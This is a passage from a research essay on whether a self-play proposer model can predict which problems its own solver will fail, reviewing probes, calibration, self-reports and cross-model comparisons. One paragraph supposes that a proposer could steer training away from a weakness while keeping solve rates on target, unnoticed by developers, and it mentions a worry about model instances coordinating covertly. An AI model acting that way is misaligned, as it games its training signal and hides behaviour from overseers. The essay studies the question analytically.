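# Does a problem-writing language model know where its own solver will fail?

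## What would it mean for a problem-writing model to know where its solver will fail?

Proposer–solver self-play is a method of training language models on problems that a language model has written. The proposer writes a problem, the solver attempts it, and the outcome changes how both behave in later rounds. In many versions a single network plays both roles, so the proposer and solver share weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and differ only in their prompts. Developers like the method because it needs few or no human-written problems, and problems with reliable answers are expensive to collect.

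Because the proposer and solver share weights, the proposer may know something about the solver's weaknesses that another, equally capable model would not. But a proposer without this knowledge can also write problems that its solver fails, and the main difficulty is telling the two cases apart.

### One round of self-play

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) built one of the simplest versions. They borrowed the two-role design from earlier work on robots and ran both roles on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. In the arithmetic experiment, they prompted the proposer to write a problem with unpredictable-looking numbers of up to three digits, and not to solve it. The proposer wrote 563 + 247 − 189 at the start of training, 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7 at step 10, and 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 at step 20.

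The network receives that last problem under the solver's prompt and writes four separate attempts. It draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its own probability distribution, so the attempts can differ. In the attempt that Chen and colleagues print, the solver multiplies 52 by 2, divides 384 by 104 to get about 3.69, keeps only the integer part, and ends with 235. The correct answer is about 235.69.

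Nothing in the loop can detect the mistake, because there is no answer key. The training program instead treats the solver's most common answer, called the pseudo-label, as correct. An attempt that matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and any other attempt gets 0. The proposer gets 1 if some but not all of the four attempts agree, and 0 if they all agree (too easy) or all differ (too hard). Suppose the four answers were 235, 235, 235 and 235.69, three of them invented here for illustration. The three wrong attempts would each get a reward of 1, the correct one would get 0, and the proposer would get 1 for a problem of seemingly suitable difficulty. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely.

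Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk of reinforcing consistent errors, but training still raised accuracy on 4,096 three-digit multiplication problems with known answers from 79.1% to 94.8%. The second figure is the best score over 100 training steps, so it slightly overstates the gain.

Other versions check answers by running software instead of taking a vote. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a loop in which the proposer writes a program and an input, and running the program supplies the answer. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes optimization problems, and standard optimization software computes the correct values.

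### Measuring failure, and predictions of failure

The basic quantity is the solve rate, the fraction of a solver's sampled attempts at a problem that are correct. *CompassPlay* (2026), a paper on how to reward proposers, gives the formula

s(x) = (1/k) · [v(x, y₁) + … + v(x, yₖ)],

where y₁ to yₖ are the k attempts at problem x, and v is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one. In the half-invented round above the solve rate is 1/4, while the agreement that the training program measures is 3/4.

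With only four attempts, the estimate is also crude. A solver with a true 50% chance of solving a problem will get all four attempts right or all four wrong one time in eight. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used 50 attempts per problem for its smaller models, but only five for a 20-billion-parameter model because of the cost.

A low solve rate counts against the solver only if the problem is valid, meaning well-posed with a determinate correct answer. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes a request that its proposer wrote after 1,000 rounds of training: build a submarine that can dive to 100 meters, using only a 12-liter scuba tank. A poor answer to that request shows very little about the solver. Jiang and colleagues guard against invalid problems by giving the proposer zero reward unless the software can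 read the problem and solve it to a definite optimum.

A failure mode is a kind of mistake that a solver makes repeatedly across different problems. Dropping the fractional part of a quotient would be a failure mode if the solver kept doing it in other division problems. Solve rates alone do not reveal failure modes, since the solver may fail for unrelated reasons on two problems that both have a solve rate of 1/4.

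Calibration and AUC both measure how well a model predicts its failures. Calibration is how closely the model's stated probabilities of being correct match how often it is correct. When a calibrated model gives itself a 70% chance, it succeeds about 70% of the time. AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random problem the model solves than to a random problem it fails, with 0.5 as chance. A model that solves 80% of problems and states "80%" for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 because its predictions don't separate hard problems from easy ones.

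Some ways of predicting failure don't rely on what the model says. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. For example, a probe might use the activations at the end of a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about failure, but the model may not be able to use that information when writing a problem.

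### What the two roles share

A proposer that shares its solver's weights has the same stored facts, and possibly the same signals about which facts are missing. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified directions in a model's activations that mark whether it recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film, well enough to recall facts about it. Manipulating these directions could make the model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent details about unfamiliar ones. A proposer with the same weights has the same directions, so in principle it could write a question about a film when the direction for unfamiliar films was active.

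The roles also share learned features, the reusable components of the network's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was active on the sum 36 + 59, in a table of astronomical measurement times, and in journal citations, where the volume number helps predict the year. So a network may well use the same arithmetic features to write a sum as to solve one.

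That does not amount to knowing how the parts work. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Their trace showed instead that one pathway estimated the rough size of the total, another worked out the last digit, and the network combined the two. This is a single example, and they report that the tracing method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, it clearly shows that a model can be able to do something without accurately describing how it does it.

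The proposer also does not run the solver. It writes a problem one token at a time, computing each token in a single pass through the network, called a forward pass. None of these passes contains the solver's attempt. The solver makes its attempt later, under another prompt, in a separate and partly random computation. More generally, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) state in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* that a language model cannot execute itself to see what its output would be, and has to estimate it.

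Very short outputs might be an exception. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) speculate that a model asked for the second letter of its own hypothetical reply may compute the reply internally and then extract the letter. Their models failed on long replies, such as when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, and the researchers suspect that a reply of that length does not fit in a forward pass. The solver's 235 came from a slip partway through a chain of steps, so it seems closer to the film review case. Even with a perfect simulation, sampling is random, so a proposer could know at most the solve rate in advance.

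### Three routes to a problem the solver fails

Suppose a proposer regularly writes valid problems that its solver gets wrong. One explanation is privileged knowledge: information about a model's errors that the model has and an equally capable outsider studying the same questions lacks. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, split what a model's activations carry into a public part, such as the topic of the question, which any model can register, and a private part, such as whether this particular model's memory retrieval succeeded. Privileged knowledge is the private part. (Some papers call this introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) would keep that word for access to internal states, and prefers "self-knowledge" or "self-modeling" for predicting one's own responses.)

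In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) add that a model has privileged access only if its process is more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of a person who correctly concludes from a thermometer that they have a fever. This isn't privileged access, because anyone could have read the thermometer. By the same reasoning, a proposer that drafted twenty problems, ran the solver on each and kept those the solver failed would have no privileged access, because an outsider with access to the solver could do the same. Evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own errors is mixed. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports little, while Ashuach and colleagues find some for factual recall and none for mathematics.

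A proposer could instead rely on general knowledge of what is hard for models, since much of a problem's difficulty is common to many of them. Ashuach and colleagues compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and found that pairs of them were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Part of that agreement is chance, since two models that are each right 70% of the time and err independently would agree on 58% of questions. The rest is still enough for an outsider to find many of a solver's failures by asking what would be hard for any model of that size.

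The remaining route is feedback from measured solve rates. Binder and colleagues discuss a model that correctly reports being bad at three-digit multiplication. If it had received many examples of negative feedback on such problems, another model given the same examples could have reached the same conclusion. The proposer in *Self-Questioning Language Models* receives such feedback through its reward, and a proposer with different weights could receive it too. *CompassPlay* uses two separate networks in its theorem-proving experiments.

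Chen and colleagues think the feedback matters. They had the model write 6,400 problems before training began, with instructions to range from easy to hard, and the solver learned less from these than from problems written during training. They suspect that models cannot reliably follow an instruction such as "generate difficult" without feedback. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the advance problems were also written in batches of 16 and were much less varied. Another result suggests that feedback matters less: when they never updated the proposer, multiplication accuracy still reached 93.4%, against 94.8% with an update every five steps. But the two roles share weights, so training the solver would have changed the proposals even then.

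Only privileged knowledge depends on shared weights. Sharing weights can have other benefits, which papers on self-play often stress. Jiang and colleagues credit it with transferring skill between the roles, and *Evolve on Graph* (2026) argues that a network that searches a database of linked facts gains experience from both posing questions and answering them. But practice at writing problems can make a network better at solving them without helping it predict which ones it will fail.

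The distinction matters because the proposer decides what the solver practices. A proposer that knew the solver's weaknesses could aim training at them. Kuba and colleagues hope for this when they reward their proposer for queries on which the solver scores badly. But the proposer could also steer training away from a weakness. A reward based on the solve rate would not prevent this, because equally difficult problems can exercise different skills. *CompassPlay* rewarded a proposer for problems whose effect on the solver's weights resembled that of a chosen reference set. Compared with a reward for difficulty, this raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. Hypothetically, then, a proposer could keep its solve rates on target while neglecting some skill, and a developer who watched only those rates would not notice.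 Binder and colleagues raise a related worry, that instances of an introspective model might coordinate without communicating, but they saw no clear improvement in coordination when they tested their trained models.

### The own-weights advantage

A test for privileged knowledge has to compare proposers. Let f(P,S) be the failure rate of solver S on valid problems written by proposer P. If f(A,A) exceeds f(B,A), solver A fails more often on its own problems than on model B's, but this alone doesn't show privileged knowledge, because A may write problems that are harder for every solver. Models do differ a lot in how hard their questions are. In *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), eight models wrote and answered questions about indirect and playful Chinese online comments. Most scored above 89% on Qwen's questions, while several scored below 50% on Llama's.

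The own-weights advantage deals with this by making the comparison in both directions:

½[f(A,A) − f(B,A) + f(B,B) − f(A,B)]

This works if each failure rate is the sum of the author's skill at writing hard problems (h), the solver's general weakness (w), and an extra amount d that appears only when author and solver have the same weights. Then f(A,A) − f(B,A) equals h_A − h_B + d, because the solver is the same in both terms and w cancels. Likewise, f(B,B) − f(A,B) equals h_B − h_A + d. Adding the two differences cancels the h terms and leaves 2d, so half the sum is d.

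Two invented cases show the difference it makes.

| Invented case | f(A,A) | f(B,A) | f(B,B) | f(A,B) | Own-weights advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each solver fails more on problems from its own weights | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 | ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10 |
| A is the better author against both solvers | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | ½(0.10 − 0.10) = 0 |

Anyone who looked only at solver A would see 0.40 against 0.30 in both rows and might conclude that A had self-knowledge in both. Binder and colleagues addressed a similar problem by training pairs of models to predict each other in both directions, so that a difference in general ability would not be mistaken for self-knowledge.

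The advantage can also be negative. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, most models did better on their own questions than on other models' questions, perhaps because the phrasing suited them. However, that comparison does not control for how well each model writes questions.

Existing benchmarks often lack the numbers needed for the formula. In *MathDuels* (2026), 19 models wrote 30 mathematics problems each, but every model attempted only the problems written by the other 18, so there is no f(A,A). Even if models had also attempted their own problems, with only 30 problems each, failure rates around 0.4 and one attempt per problem, the standard error of the advantage could be as large as 0.09, about the size of the effect in the table's top row.

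The answer key has to come from outside both models. Chen and colleagues point out that a proposer's own solution deserves no more trust than the solver's, because the same network produces both. If model A wrote the key and made the same mistake as solver A, the failure would count as a success, and f(A,A) would be too low because it missed exactly the errors of most interest.

Training history alone could also produce a positive advantage if proposer A has trained on solver A's results and proposer B on solver B's. A fairer test gives the outsider the same evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does this for predictions of behavior. It trains one model on records of that model's behavior and a second model on the same records, then compares how well each predicts the first model's behavior.

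## Can a model tell in advance which questions it will get wrong?

To aim at its solver's weaknesses, a proposer needs the network to have a signal, before the solver starts, that separates the questions the solver will get right from those it will get wrong. In an early attempt to find such a signal, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models, including one with 52 billion parameters, to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022).

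The training data came from each model's own attempts at the questions, with 30 answers per question. If 20 were correct and 10 were wrong, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". With the usual logarithmic loss, predicting "I know" with probability p gives a total loss of −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p) on these 30 copies. This is lowest at p = 2/3, the fraction of correct answers, so P(IK) is an estimate of the solve rate.

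Kadavath and colleagues read P(IK) from a value head, an extra output on the network beside those that predict the next token. They also trained a model to write its confidence as a percentage, in steps of ten. They hoped this would work much better on unfamiliar kinds of question, but it did not.

The models predicted P(IK) well, and this skill partly carried over to tasks outside their training, though their calibration was worse there. This matters for self-play because a proposer's problems keep changing, as Chen and colleagues' arithmetic problems did within 20 training steps. A predictor fitted to the earlier problems might still rank the later ones fairly well but be wrong about how likely the solver is to solve them.

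### Reading success from activations

A probe needs less training than this because it doesn't change the network. In February 2026, Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to predict a model's success on mathematics and coding problems before it had written anything.

They first ran each problem through the model, stopping just before the answer would begin. The chat format puts a few fixed tokens after the problem, including a marker that opens the model's turn. These tokens are the same for every problem, but their activations depend on everything earlier in the prompt, so they can hold information about the whole problem. At each layer, the activations at one such token form a long list of numbers, h.

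The researchers then had the model answer each problem several times and checked the answers against a key. They used the results to fit a list of weights, w, so that the weighted sum w·h predicted either the solve rate or whether the model would succeed. They chose the layer and token that worked best on a validation set and ran the chosen probe once on test problems. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they used 6,000 problems for fitting, 1,500 for validation and 5,000 for the test.

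The table gives the AUC on mathematics alongside that of a classifier that saw only which words the problem contained. For the two Qwen models, success means a single answer was right. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025 with an adjustable amount of reasoning, success means the most common of five answers was right.

| Model | Problems solved | AUC of probe | AUC from words alone |
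|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

So the activations contain more information about success than the wording alone does, but the margin varies a lot. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, problem length predicted single-answer success better than the probe did (0.73 against 0.68). On coding problems, the best probe reached 0.91, but the word-based classifier reached up to 0.86, so most of that signal was available from the problem's wording.

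Whether a model will answer correctly may be easier to predict for factual questions than for reasoning problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite Cencerrado and colleagues (2025), whose probes did well on factual questions but reached an AUC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

The decline from 0.78 to 0.64 as GPT-OSS-20B reasons more is the most important result for self-play, where solvers usually reason at length. The exact figures are uncertain because they average three test sets, one of which, the AIME 2025 contest, has only 30 problems. The model solved 93.3% of those at high reasoning, so that part of the average depends on two failures. But on a set with 2,975 test problems, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the solve rate also fell with more reasoning, from 0.58 to 0.50 and then 0.40.

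One plausible reason is that more reasoning puts more computation between the probe's reading and the final answer. The activations at the end of the question may hold no sign of a mistake or correction the model makes many steps later. The information may also still be there, but in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up. When the researchers tried a slightly more complex probe at high reasoning, the AUC rose to 0.76 but the correlation with the solve rate fell to 0.11, so this remains unsettled.

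Even an imperfect signal has uses. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose one of five model settings for each MATH problem. This matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort and cost about 70% less.

### Hard for people, hard for the model

The set with 2,975 test problems comes from the AMC, a mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Each problem has a difficulty score estimated from students' results. Lugoloobi and colleagues could therefore use the same activations to train one probe to predict how hard students find a problem and another to predict how often the model solves it. They compared the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

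The probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's solve rate. Part of this gap comes from noisy labels. GPT-OSS-20B attempted each problem five times, so the estimate for a true solve rate of 50% has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and no probe could closely match estimates that noisy. The Qwen2.5-Math models made 50 attempts per problem, which cuts the standard error to 7 points, but their probes still reached only 0.64.

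How hard students find a problem is a poor guide to whether the model will fail on it. At every level of reasoning, the probe for the model's own difficulty predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than students' scores did. The model also wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that students find hard, even when it reliably solved them.

A proposer may therefore go wrong if a request for a hard problem mainly activates the stronger signal. It will then write problems that are hard for students, whether or not they are hard for its solver. An outsider could do much the same, since the word-based classifier had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty without access to the model.

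### What happens to these signals during training

In self-play the weights change after every round, so a signal that exists at the start may not last. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tracked two difficulty signals through reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 MATH problems and fitted new probes to the model after each step. The model's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43.

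Probes for human difficulty, again on AMC problems, held steady or improved. Probes for model difficulty, on GSM8K, lost up to half their performance in the early and middle layers. After removing the overall trend across training steps, the researchers found that copies with a stronger human-difficulty signal scored higher on the test, while copies with a stronger model-difficulty signal scored slightly lower.

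"Model difficulty" means something different here than in the 2026 study. The labels came from other language models' results on a public leaderboard, and they stayed fixed while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved. The network was losing information about which problems are hard for other models, but it may have kept or even gained information about its own failures. The two kinds of label also belong to different problem sets, and the probe results come from a single training run. I'd want to see results with labels that track the model's own solve rate before concluding that reinforcement learning erodes a model's information about its own failures.

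The bigger problem for a proposer is that the set of problems its solver fails changes during training. A gain of 11.5 points means that at least 11.5% of the test problems went from failed to solved within 43 steps, and anything the proposer had learned about those problems was then out of date. Shared weights help in one respect, because every update to the solver also updates the proposer. But an update that rewards right answers does not specifically preserve information about which answers will be wrong. Lugoloobi and Russell could refit their probes at each step, whereas a proposer has only its reward to keep its predictions up to date. If training mainly strengthens the human-difficulty signal, a proposer could hypothetically get better at writing problems that look hard while becoming less able to predict which ones its solver will fail.

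### What models say about their chances

A proposer has no probe attached to it, so a model's own report of its chances is closer to what a proposer could use. Ezra and colleagues tested such reports in August 2025 with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects. They gave each model 250 groups of four questions and asked it to sort each group from easiest to hardest for itself. The model answered the questions in separate sessions. They counted questions it got right as easier than questions it got wrong, and ranked questions with the same result by how many tokens the model used, with fewer tokens meaning easier.

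The larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for chance. GPT-4.1 reached 73% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71%. Reasoning gave no advantage in ordering pairs. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and four comparable models without reasoning averaged 68.7%, although the reasoning models answered more questions correctly (88.2% compared with 80.1%).

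These scores are only weak evidence about whether a model can predict its failures. If a model gets 88.2% of questions right, a random pair of questions contains one success and one failure only about 21% of the time (2 × 0.882 × 0.118). At 80.1%, the figure is 32%. For the other pairs, the score depends on guessing which answer will be longer. The models also saw the correct answers while ranking the questions, which could make a question look easier than it would to a solver.

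Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got a better result with a more direct test in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*. They asked gpt-oss-120b, a larger version of GPT-OSS-20B, to estimate its chance of solving each competition problem in a single attempt, and told it not to work on the problem first. Its estimates predicted success with an AUC of 0.859. Where it estimated a chance of 80% or more, it solved 97% of the problems, and where it estimated less than 20%, it solved 14%.

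Some of this came from the prompt, which included the benchmark's own difficulty rating for each problem. The rating alone had an AUC of 0.773, so the model did add something. The model gave a usable estimate for only 329 of the 423 test problems. In 72 cases, its reply reached the length limit before it stated a number. On the tuning problems, most missing estimates occurred because the model started solving the problem despite the instruction not to. Some of the usable estimates may also rest on partial attempts at a solution rather than on prediction alone.

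The result also depends on the subject. Yang and colleagues asked for a second estimate after the model had answered, which should be easier. The AUC was 0.885 on mathematics but only 0.58 and 0.61 on two versions of a biology benchmark. On the version with the 0.58 AUC, gpt-oss-120b answered 19% of questions correctly and gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 45%. Google's Gemma-4-31B had a higher AUC on that version (0.86) than on mathematics (0.80), so at least one model can predict its errors in biology.

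Overconfidence of this kind is a separate problem from poor ranking. If a model overestimated every solve rate by 20 percentage points, its AUC would not change, and a proposer selecting the hardest of ten drafts would still pick the right one. But a proposer selecting a problem with a 50% solve rate would pick one whose actual rate was 30%.

Models seem especially prone to overconfidence about text presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the same answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. All six models were more confident when it was in their own turn, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how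 the researchers asked. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 points.

These judgments come after an answer, so they don't measure whether a model can predict its errors in advance. They are still relevant to proposers that write a solution along with each problem, because such a proposer would be judging its own text, which inflated confidence here.

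Other self-ratings may predict failure better than confidence does. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on several scales, including confidence, ability and effort. Effort was most often the best predictor of failure. Using the best scale instead of confidence raised the AUC by 7 to 10 points on average, though choosing that scale after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. Effort worked best for reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability worked best for recall. Failures were also easier to predict on recall tasks than on multi-step reasoning, as in the earlier probe work that Lugoloobi and colleagues cite.

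A model's behavior can also signal that it is likely to fail. In a preliminary study for *Search2Skill*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) let four Qwen3 models, from 8 to 235 billion parameters, either answer science questions directly or search the web first. The models searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong than on questions they got right.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether the models could identify what they were missing, which is closer to knowing a failure mode than giving a single probability is. When a model searched and still failed, it named the capability it thought it lacked. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, made its own diagnosis from the failed attempts and the correct solution. Failures where the two diagnoses agreed made up 14.3% of questions on average. This agreement means less if the diagnoses were broad, since two models could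 easily agree on "organic chemistry" without either identifying the mistake.

### Guessing and self-knowledge

Another way to test self-knowledge is to let a model decline to answer, and count how often it guesses instead. A guessing rate can be defined as the share of questions the model attempted and got wrong, out of all those it did not answer correctly:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer).

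A model can have a low rate without being able to predict which questions it will get wrong. For example, a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The rate depends both on how well a model can tell its likely failures from its likely successes and on the level of confidence it requires before answering. Developers can change that confidence threshold through training without improving the model's ability to predict its failures. The rate also doesn't measure how many questions the model declined but could have answered.

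Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, separated the two. They asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether the model knew the answer to each one. They measured how often a model answered yes when its trivia answer was right and how often it did so when its trivia answer was wrong, converted each rate into a position on a normal curve, and subtracted the second from the first. The result, d′, is 0 if a model's claims to know are unrelated to whether its answers are right, and it stays the same if only the model's overall tendency to say yes changes. The percentages below follow from the rates they report.

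| Model | Says it knows when right | Says it knows when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same d′, meaning they were about equally good at telling which answers they knew. Claude was more cautious. It claimed to know the answer to 53% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 77% for GPT 5.2, but it also said it did not know the answer to 16% of the questions it got right, compared with 5% for GPT 5.2. A comparison of guessing rates alone would therefore have favored Claude. Under the standard assumptions behind d′, a value of 0.95 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75, and 0.68 to about 0.68. All three models answered more than 85% of the questions correctly, so they had few failures to predict, and their claims were a respectable but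 far from reliable warning of those failures.

Simple agreement scores have a similar flaw. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model's yes or no about its own ability matches its result. A model can score well by always saying yes when the questions are easy, or always saying no when they are very hard. This effect appears in Park and colleagues' data, where Gemini 3 Flash has the highest agreement of the three models (91%) but the lowest d′.

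### From recognizing a hard question to writing one

Most of these experiments start with a finished benchmark question, whereas a proposer has to write the question. The probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues read activations at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole problem. Those activations do not exist when a proposer chooses its first words. They could appear once the draft is complete, but by then the proposer has made its choices. A probe fitted under the solver's prompt also might not work on activations produced under the proposer's prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues note that their probes are sensitive to token position, and they did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code.

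A probe also has an advantage over the network, because the researchers fitted its weights to thousands of problems with known results. Later layers of the network may not combine the same activations in the same way. Some evidence suggests that models do use difficulty signals. Lugoloobi and Russell pushed the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B toward the "easy" end of the human-difficulty direction while it was solving problems. Its accuracy improved, its answers became shorter, and it wrote more program code. So this direction influences how the model solves problems, but the experiment didn't test whether it influences which problems the model writes.

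Even a signal that a model can put into words may have little effect on what it does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models rate the effort a hard task would take and then decide whether to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 28.2% when it had to answer everything to 39.4% on the questions it chose to answer. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy barely changed, from 52.4% to 53.0%, because it seldom declined at the right times, even though its ratings before answering were informative. Training can narrow this kind of gap. Park and colleagues used it to raise the d′ of the small model Qwen2.5-3B from 0.29 to 1.02.

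A proposer could get around the timing problem by writing several drafts, estimating its chance of solving each, and keeping the ones with the lowest estimates. In Yang and colleagues' data, gpt-oss-120b failed about 48% of the 329 problems with usable estimates, but about 80% of the 133 where it estimated its chance of success at below 40%. A similar increase would be a large improvement for a proposer, though part of it would come from general difficulty that an outsider could also judge.

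Those were competition problems with known answers. Among a proposer's own drafts, some of those rated least likely to be solved would be invalid, like the request for a submarine made from a scuba tank, so a low estimate alone can't be used to tell whether a problem is hard or broken.

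## Does a model predict its own errors better than another model can?

Some of gpt-oss-120b's accuracy in predicting its own success on competition problems came from information that any reader of the problem has. A geometry problem with an unusual condition looks harder than a routine exercise to a teacher or another language model, and most solvers do fail it more often. A model can therefore predict its own errors well without privileged knowledge. To show privileged knowledge, it has to predict those errors better than an outsider given the same questions.

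Whether a model seems to predict its own errors unusually well depends on the outside predictor it is compared with, because a weak one makes almost any self-prediction look based on privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a stricter standard from Song and colleagues, under which the model must beat every outside predictor that uses no more computation than it does. In the self-report tests the paper covers, a linear probe on the input embeddings (the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them) matched the model's own performance.

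### Two large models predict each other

*Generalized Correctness Models*, from September 2025, compares two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, each trained to predict whether a named target model would answer an MMLU question correctly. Each predictor was trained on about 10,000 questions with known results and tested on about 3,500 new ones. Its prediction was the probability it gave to the word "yes". One version saw only the question, and the other also saw the target model's answer.

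| Predictor | Target | Accuracy, question only | AUC, question only | Accuracy, with answer | AUC, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

When the predictors saw only the question, which model did the predicting made almost no difference to accuracy. But accuracy is a poor measure here, because Qwen2.5-72B answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama3-70B answers 78.3%, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as any of these predictors. AUC is more informative, since always predicting success would score only 0.5.

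The two-way comparison behind the own-weights advantage can also be made with AUC. Qwen2.5-72B's AUC was 0.031 higher than Llama3-70B's when both predicted Qwen2.5-72B's results, and Llama3-70B's was 0.006 lower than Qwen2.5-72B's when both predicted Llama3-70B's results. Averaging these two differences cancels out the models' general skill at predicting and leaves a self-prediction advantage of about 0.013. The same calculation gives 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Qwen3-8B.

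All three figures are positive but too small to mean much. The paper lists two AUCs, 0.719 and 0.730, for Qwen2.5-7B predicting its own errors from the question alone, so results for the same pairing can differ by about as much as the supposed advantage.

Showing the predictor the answer changes what the test measures. When shown Llama3-70B's answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether they were correct much better than Llama3-70B did (0.875 against 0.788), probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly and so could check Llama's work. Llama3-70B was less able to check its own work, because false information that led it to a wrong answer would also lead it to judge that answer correct.

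*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) shows that a second model can predict a model's errors much better than that model's own uncertainty does. The prediction was based on how improbable the second model rated the words in the first model's answer. On MMLU, this measure predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. When Qwen2.5-7B read the answers of OLMo-7B, a model of the same size, the AUCs were 0.896 and 0.503. On trivia questions without a supporting passage, however, Qwen2.5-7B's own uncertainty predicted its errors better than Llama-3-8B's ratings did (0.823 against 0.748).

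The version without answers is therefore the fairer test of self-knowledge. It also better matches the proposer's situation, because a proposer has the problem but no attempt from the solver.

*Generalized Correctness Models* also tests how well one model can predict another's errors after training on records of past results. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, and another only on the results of Qwen3-8B itself. The first copy predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better, with an AUC of 0.867 against 0.835. It also predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training data, better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own results (0.876 against 0.853). These predictors saw the answers, so part of the gain probably came from more practice at marking. When predictors did not see the answers, training on many models still raised accuracy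 by about 2 percentage points. So other models' results contain a lot of information about which questions a given model will fail.

### How agreement can hide private information

Models might still have some privileged knowledge of their own errors despite these near-zero differences. In April 2026, Ashuach and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons could have missed it because models often succeed and fail on the same questions.

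Suppose a target model and an outsider both answer 1,000 questions. On 800 of them they are both right or both wrong, and on the other 200 only one is right. If the outsider predicts the target's results by reporting its own, it labels 800 questions correctly, or 80%, without any information about the target. It labels the other 200 wrongly.

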